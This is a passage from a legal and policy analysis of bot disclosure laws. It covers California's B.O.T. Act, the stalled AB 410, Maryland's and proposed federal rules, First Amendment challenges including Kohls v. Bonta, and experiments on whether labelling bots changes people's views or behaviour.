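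A more basic difficulty with political bots is that the Unfair Competition Law concerns unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A vendor that sells bot services is clearly in business, but a volunteer who runs a network from home is not, and a campaign or foreign government fits the description poorly. Private suits under it also require a loss of money or property, which a misled voter will rarely have suffered. Enforcement is therefore less certain for the act's election provisions than for its commercial ones.

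There appears to be no publicly reported enforcement action under the act, against a political bot or any other kind, so no court has settled what "substantially all" means or how much deception about content the act requires. The act may still have led businesses to add labels to avoid the risk of enforcement.

### The attempt to widen the act

In February 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced a bill to remove several of these limits. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), as amended that April, anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it identified itself in its first communication with a person, answered truthfully when asked whether it was human, and did not mislead anyone about its identity. These duties would have applied whatever the bot's purpose, without proof that its user meant to deceive anyone about a sale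 or an election.

The bill would also have let the attorney general and various local prosecutors seek an injunction or a penalty of $1,000 per violation. This is less than the $2,500 available under the Unfair Competition Law, but prosecutors would not have had to show a business practice.

AB 410 would, however, have narrowed the law's coverage of political bots. It redefined a bot as an account or application that a reasonable person could take for human and whose actions or posts are substantially all "outputs of generative artificial intelligence". The law would no longer have covered accounts that repeat prewritten messages, as the bots of 2016 mostly did and the accounts in the Smith example do. A vendor could therefore have avoided the revised act by using older technology.

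Limiting the bill to autonomous communication created another loophole. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) explains that the amendments would exempt bots with some form of human oversight. The bill's text did not say how much oversight was enough, so an operator might have argued that having an employee approve hundreds of AI-written replies at a time qualified.

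AB 410 would have repealed the provision that relieves platforms of any duty. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, platforms would then have had to comply when they themselves used bots to communicate with people. The bill would not have required them to search for other people's bots.

LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the bill passed the Assembly 77–2 and the Senate Judiciary Committee 13–0. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) lists Microsoft among its supporters. But the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, which stopped it from reaching the Senate floor. Cost may have been a factor. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) warned of "potentially significant costs" to the courts from new lawsuits, at about $10,500 in staff time for each eight-hour court day.

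In late August 2026, GovBuddy's *AB 410* (2025) still showed the hold as the bill's last recorded action. The two-year legislative session is now over, so the bill has apparently died and the 2018 wording remains in force.

### Rules aimed at campaigns

Maryland's law is narrower and combines the two kinds of notice. The Maryland Statutes' *Use of bot to publish, distribute or disseminate campaign material* (2020) copies California's definition of a bot but applies only to candidates, campaign finance entities, certain others who must register under state election law, and their agents. If they try to influence an election by using a bot to distribute campaign material to people in the state, they must disclose this clearly on the material. Prosecutors need not prove an intent to mislead. If a campaign does not comply, the State Board of Elections may seek to have the bot removed.

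Maryland requires this notice in addition to an "authority line", which the Maryland State Board of Elections' *Summary Guide* describes as a statement of who is responsible for producing and distributing campaign material. The board counts social media accounts as campaign material, so a voter in a Maryland election should learn both that an account is automated and who is behind it. Together, these requirements address the astroturfing gap more directly than any of the other laws do, at least for campaigns the state already regulates, but they do not cover an unregistered volunteer or a foreign government.

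In Congress, Senator Dianne Feinstein of California proposed much stricter rules. Her Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act, introduced in June 2018 and again in July 2019, would have required labels for bots in general and banned many political uses. According to Bill Sponsor's *Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), the Senate bill would have barred candidates and political parties from using bots for public communications, and from soliciting, accepting, buying or selling such software. It would also have barred political committees, corporations and unions from using bots to urge people to vote for or against a candidate, or in electioneering communications.

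Under this bill, the committee in the Smith example could not have hired its vendor to spread a video urging people to vote for Smith, even if every account carried a label. Smith could not have bought the service either. But if "public communications" had the FEC's meaning, the ban on using bots would not have covered a candidate's free posts, and only the ban on acquiring the software would have applied.

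The rest of the bill put duties on platforms, which California's law had avoided. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), a companion bill by Representative Slotkin, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to require social media providers to make users disclose bots that impersonate or replicate human activity. Providers would also have had to look for undisclosed bots and remove their posts, while giving human users a chance to show that they had complied. The House text contains no ban on candidates or parties.

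Both versions left the definition of a bot to the FTC, which would have had a year to write one broad enough not to be "limited to current technology". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Congress was avoiding the hardest decision in the bill. Automation ranges from tools that schedule a person's posts to programs that argue with strangers, and Cato thought the instruction to write broadly virtually guaranteed an overbroad rule. Cato also expected platforms to remove too much to avoid penalties, and compared the ban on campaign bots to a ban on megaphones at rallies.

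Cato's criticism of the definition is persuasive. The bill limited the FTC to software "intended to impersonate or replicate human activity", but a scheduling tool also replicates human activity. Under the Senate version, the FTC's definition would also have determined which software a candidate could use at all. The megaphone comparison is less apt, since a megaphone makes one speaker louder without making the speaker look like a crowd. LegiScan's *Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2018* (2018) and its record of the 2019 bill show that both Senate versions died in committee.

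### Newer chatbot laws

Recent disclosure laws mostly concern chatbots that companies offer to users. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in 2026. Ungovr's *California*, a guide to the state's AI rules, lists it beside the B.O.T. Act. SB 243 applies to operators of platforms whose chatbots can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake such a chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is artificial. The law probably does not cover a vendor's fake voter accounts on X, because the vendor does not offer the public a companion service. Its application would be less clear for a persona that befriended voters over several weeks.

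Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has a wider scope. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An account that uses a language model to argue with voters in the EU could fall under this duty. A simple script that posts stock messages generally would not, because the act does not count it as an AI system. Article 50 also requires disclosure when AI-generated text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither duty requires the operator of a covert account to say who paid for it.

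## Are bot disclosure laws constitutional, enforceable and effective?

A year after the 2018 article, Calo and Madeline Lamo, a fellow at the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, published a detailed critique of bot disclosure. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) examines a generic law that would make every automated account that interacts socially online identify itself as automated. Lamo and Calo admit that such a law looks harmless, since it silences nobody and does not ask who runs the account. But they argue that it fits the harms poorly, that enforcing it could expose anonymous people, and that labels would make bots easy to block as a class.

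Howard, Woolley and Calo conclude that the First Amendment probably covers bot posts, because a person creates the program that produces them and because the amendment also protects people who want to read them.

### The constitutional tests

A disclosure law makes people say something they might not otherwise say, so courts can treat it as compelled speech. The Supreme Court has barred states from forcing schoolchildren to recite the Pledge of Allegiance and from forcing drivers to display the motto "Live Free or Die". States can require more of advertisers. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), they may require factual disclosures that are reasonably related to preventing consumer deception. A notice on a sales bot is therefore much easier to defend than one on a bot that writes poems.

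A state could also defend a bot law as a rule about the manner of speech, like a limit on the volume of a concert. Such a rule must be content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on the subject of the speech. It must also be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest and leave speakers other good ways to convey their message. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court said that a ban on sound trucks for political speech only would depend on content even if it treated every party alike.

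A blanket bot law is content-neutral but covers far more speech than the state has reason to regulate. A law confined to sales and elections, like California's B.O.T. Act, is better tailored, but it depends on the content of speech and so doesn't qualify as a regulation of only the manner of speech. Lamo and Calo still prefer the narrower kind, and accept that courts would have to judge it as compelled speech.

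### Art bots and fake crowds

Some bots work only if people are unsure what they are. Lamo and Calo mention @MagicRealismBot, an account that posted story ideas and may have been automated. They also describe an experiment in which the political scientist Kevin Munger used bots posing as black or white men to rebuke Twitter users for using a racist slur. The rebukes worked best when they seemed to come from white men with many followers. A label would have ruined the experiment, and concern about elections does not justify requiring one.

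A blanket law would also miss much of the harm. Citing the 2018 article, Lamo and Calo point out that many harms come from large numbers of bots, which pad a politician's following, push a topic onto a list of trends, or flood a hashtag until nobody can use it for discussion. A voter who checks a few accounts may find the labels, but the total is still inflated. In the Smith example, all 2,000 accounts could carry labels and still make the campaign's hashtag trend.

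### The local critic and the prosecutor

The Supreme Court has long protected anonymous political speech. In *Talley v. California* (1960), it struck down a city ordinance that required handbills to carry the name and address of whoever issued them, reasoning that persecuted groups have often had to criticise their rulers anonymously or not at all. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a similar state rule for campaign literature. The protection has limits, especially around elections. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Court let Washington State release the names of people who had signed a referendum petition.

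Lamo and Calo argue that enforcing a bot disclosure law could threaten the right to speak anonymously, even though the label itself names nobody. They imagine a Twitter account that posts eccentric criticism of local politicians. One politician, who is up for re-election, notices the account answering his followers with variations on the same complaint, suspects it is a bot and goes to the local prosecutor. If the account is a bot, the prosecutor needs its operator's name to bring charges. If a person writes the posts, that person must come forward to prove it, and the politician may learn who the critic is.

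A platform or a trusted third party could vouch that an account belongs to a human without revealing who that person is, but the prosecutor would not have to accept its word. When Lamo and Calo wrote, most people could prove they were human by holding a conversation. They expected this to stop working as bots improved, and since the arrival of language models it has.

They overstate the point when they write that no bill they had seen gave people accused of being bots a way to prove they were human. Feinstein's bill would have let users show that they had complied, though it did not guarantee their anonymity in the process.

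California's intent requirements reduce the danger to anonymous speakers, because a prosecutor must prove deception as well as automation. But some danger remains, because an investigator may want a name long before there is proof of either. Courts already partly address this problem in defamation cases. Under the widely used *Dendrite* standard, a plaintiff who wants to unmask an anonymous speaker must notify the speaker, identify the offending statements and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The court then weighs the harm to each side. A bot law could require similar steps before anyone could force a platform to hand over a name.

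### Blocking bots as a class

The third objection is that labels would make it easier for others to suppress bots. Once every bot carries a label, software can find and sort them all. Users may then demand a button that hides every bot, and platforms may ban bots to avoid disputes over who is human. A foreign government that dislikes criticism from bots could block them without identifying them first. Lamo and Calo concede that courts might see no First Amendment violation in this, because private companies or other states would do the blocking.

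This objection weakens the first one. If labels let a platform sort bots from people, the platform could also leave labelled accounts out of follower counts and trend lists, which would reduce the harms of scale that labels supposedly miss. Which effect prevails depends on what platforms do with the information, and California's law leaves that to them. It also depends on whether operators label their bots honestly, since platforms would still count an unlabelled bot as a person.

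### What Lamo and Calo would accept

Lamo and Calo do not oppose all regulation of bots, or even all mandatory disclosure. They make four recommendations:

- Governments should first try existing law, updated where necessary, against harassment, exploitation of vulnerable people and election interference.
- New rules should address a particular kind of bot in a particular context and rest on a specific harm. Commercial bots may be the best place to start, because commercial speech has less protection.
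- Legislators should plan for enforcement, for example by letting a third party verify that an account is human, or by penalising people who falsely report someone as a bot to silence them.
- Governments should recognise that an official category of "bot speech" may help others to censor it.

In their second recommendation, Howard, Woolley and Calo name bots that political action committees run in coordination with a candidate as a suitable target for a specific rule. This describes the Smith example almost exactly and returns Calo to the subject of the 2018 article. Instead of requiring a label, such a rule could count the vendor's fee as a contribution, which would avoid most of the problems with compelled speech and would not affect volunteers.

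### The takedown clause

The first draft of California's bill had many of the faults that Lamo and Calo describe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) summarises the version of 14 March 2018, which covered anyone who used an undisclosed bot to interact with Californians and intended to mislead them. That version was not limited to sales or elections, so an artist who wanted an audience to wonder whether an account was human could have broken the law.

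The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, objected to California's bot bill, arguing that bot posts are often just people's speech passed through a program. Some technology companies also opposed it, while supporters hoped it would become a national model, according to CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead In California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (2018). In a letter on 21 May, EFF (2018) asked Senator Robert Hertzberg to withdraw the bill until he had fixed its constitutional problems. The letter drew on an early draft of Lamo and Calo's article.

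The draft also required platforms to let users report suspected bots. Within 72 hours of a report, the platform had to investigate and decide whether to label the account, remove it or leave it alone. EFF expected this to hurt real people. A platform might guess whether an account is a bot from mouse movements, typing rhythm or internet addresses, but these signals can mislead when someone dictates posts because of a disability or uses a privacy tool. People and software also share some accounts. Political opponents could file false reports to get a critic removed.

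Legislators deleted the clause and limited the bill to commercial transactions and elections. They also changed the definition of a bot. EFF notes that an earlier definition covered accounts designed to mimic a person, which would have included parody accounts run by hand but excluded automated posts from fake organisations.

Jamie Williams, the lawyer who had signed the May letter, cautiously welcomed the law. In a 2019 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Williams wrote that the law "may prove to be a good template" because it targets the deceptive uses that prompted it and leaves art and research alone. Williams wanted legislators to clarify whether the law contains one intent requirement or two. Williams also wrongly praised the law for covering only large platforms.

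Williams expected little from labels. Foreign operators beyond the reach of US courts will ignore the law, and people can spread hoaxes without bots. The act might at least persuade businesses and campaigns to disclose their bots.

### The case for narrow disclosure

John Frank Weaver, a lawyer who believes that the First Amendment protects speech by AI itself, still defended the narrowed bill. In *We Need the California Bot Bill, But We Need It to Be Better*, Weaver (2018) expected courts to apply "exacting scrutiny", under which a law must be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. He thought the bill would meet this standard because courts had accepted disclaimers on political advertisements as a way of informing voters. Like those disclaimers, he reasoned, a bot notice leaves speakers free to say as much as they want.

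Weaver responded to the concern about anonymity by arguing that bot operators lose nothing important, because they can post the same political message by hand from an anonymous account. This is a good answer for people who run bots, but it doesn't help the critic in Lamo and Calo's example, who already posts by hand and is accused of being a bot.

Weaver also thought removing the takedown clause was a mistake, because platforms are best placed to act and the state has few resources to enforce the law alone. If 72 hours was too short, legislators could have allowed 96 or 120. If platforms would remove too many humans, the law could have told them to suspend accounts and let people appeal. But anonymous people may have to give their names to appeal, and the high error rates of bot detectors suggest that many people would need to.

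In *I Smell a Bot*, Matthew Hines also expected the act to survive, arguing that it regulates how people communicate rather than which views they express, and that disclosing automation is a lighter burden than naming donors. The main opposing precedent is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers disclose certain facts before asking for donations.

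Hines suggested reducing the constitutional risk by dropping the election provision and widening the commercial one to cover bots that deceive people for clicks. This would cover publishers who spread false political stories for advertising revenue, but it would do little to stop Smith's supporters, who want votes, or a foreign government. Hines also doubted that transparency would be enough in the long run, and wanted future laws to hold social networks responsible as well.

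### What courts have said about labels

No court appears to have ruled on whether the B.O.T. Act is constitutional. The closest guidance comes from a challenge to AB 2839, a California law on deceptive election media, including deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). The law exempted parody and satire only if they carried a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued along with other satirists.

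The label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in text at least as large as any other text in it. In a preliminary order in October 2024, quoted in Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California’s Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*, Judge John Mendez found that this made Kohls's video "almost unviewable". In August 2025 he struck down the entire law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but held that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke" and that California had not used the least restrictive means.

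California had made the same argument as Weaver and Hines, asking the court to treat the label like a campaign-finance disclosure, which faces a less demanding test. The judge refused and held that even a pure transparency law must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, if it compels noncommercial speech. The B.O.T. Act's election provision could face the same test, though it lacks several of the features that led the judge to rule against AB 2839.

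| Issue | AB 2839 | B.O.T. Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Elections | Sales and elections |
| Viewpoint | Covered depictions that harmed a candidate, but not flattering ones | Treats all views alike |
| Label | Minimum text size, shown throughout a video | Clear and conspicuous, with no fixed size |
| Parody | Covered unless labelled | Covered only if the user means to deceive people about the content |
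| Who may sue | The government or any recipient | Not specified |

A short notice on a profile would not drown out a message as the label in *Kohls* did. The act's intent requirement also helps, but it may not be enough. In *Kohls*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that an intent to deceive voters does not by itself put speech outside the First Amendment. It relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court protected even some deliberate lies. The judge suggested narrower laws, such as one confined to false statements about when and where to vote. The act's commercial provision would therefore probably be upheld, while its election provision could be upheld or struck down. *Kohls* is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other judges.

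The same judge rejected a companion law, AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) explains. The judge based the decision on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). Weaver's proposal to restore the takedown clause would run into the same obstacle, so a state that wants platforms to police bots may need Congress to act first.

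### Do labels change what people think or do?

To test labels on political messages, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and gave a third no label. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the message persuaded people, how accurate they judged it or how willing they were to share it.

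This is strong evidence that people can know a machine wrote an argument and find it just as convincing. It is weaker evidence about bot accounts, because the participants judged an argument, not a person. A fake nurse who says she is voting for Smith offers her own experience as the reason to believe her. A bot notice would undercut that claim, but not a good argument about college sports.

Lanius, Weber and MacKenzie (2021) came closer to testing labels on accounts. They showed 299 people in the United States tweets flagged as the work of bots or as misinformation. The flags lowered participants' opinions of the tweets, though less among heavy users of social media. But participants only reported how they would react, and a warning about misinformation is much harsher than the neutral notice California requires.

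The largest effect of disclosure was in a study of sales calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to calls from human workers or from a chatbot, which told only some customers that it was a bot. The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient workers. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Disclosure can change behaviour, at least in a conversation where someone is deciding whether to trust a stranger. The result also explains why an operator might prefer to break the law, especially if nobody seems to enforce it.

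All three experiments measured how individuals responded to particular messages or calls, so they could not measure what happens when thousands of accounts make a candidate look popular. In that case, a voter may see only the trending hashtag or a news report about it, with no label attached. To study this, researchers would have to vary the labels across whole communities or feeds and track what trended, what journalists covered and how popular people thought each candidate was. They would also need to include bots whose operators ignored the rule, because people might trust unlabelled bots more if most honest operators labelled theirs.
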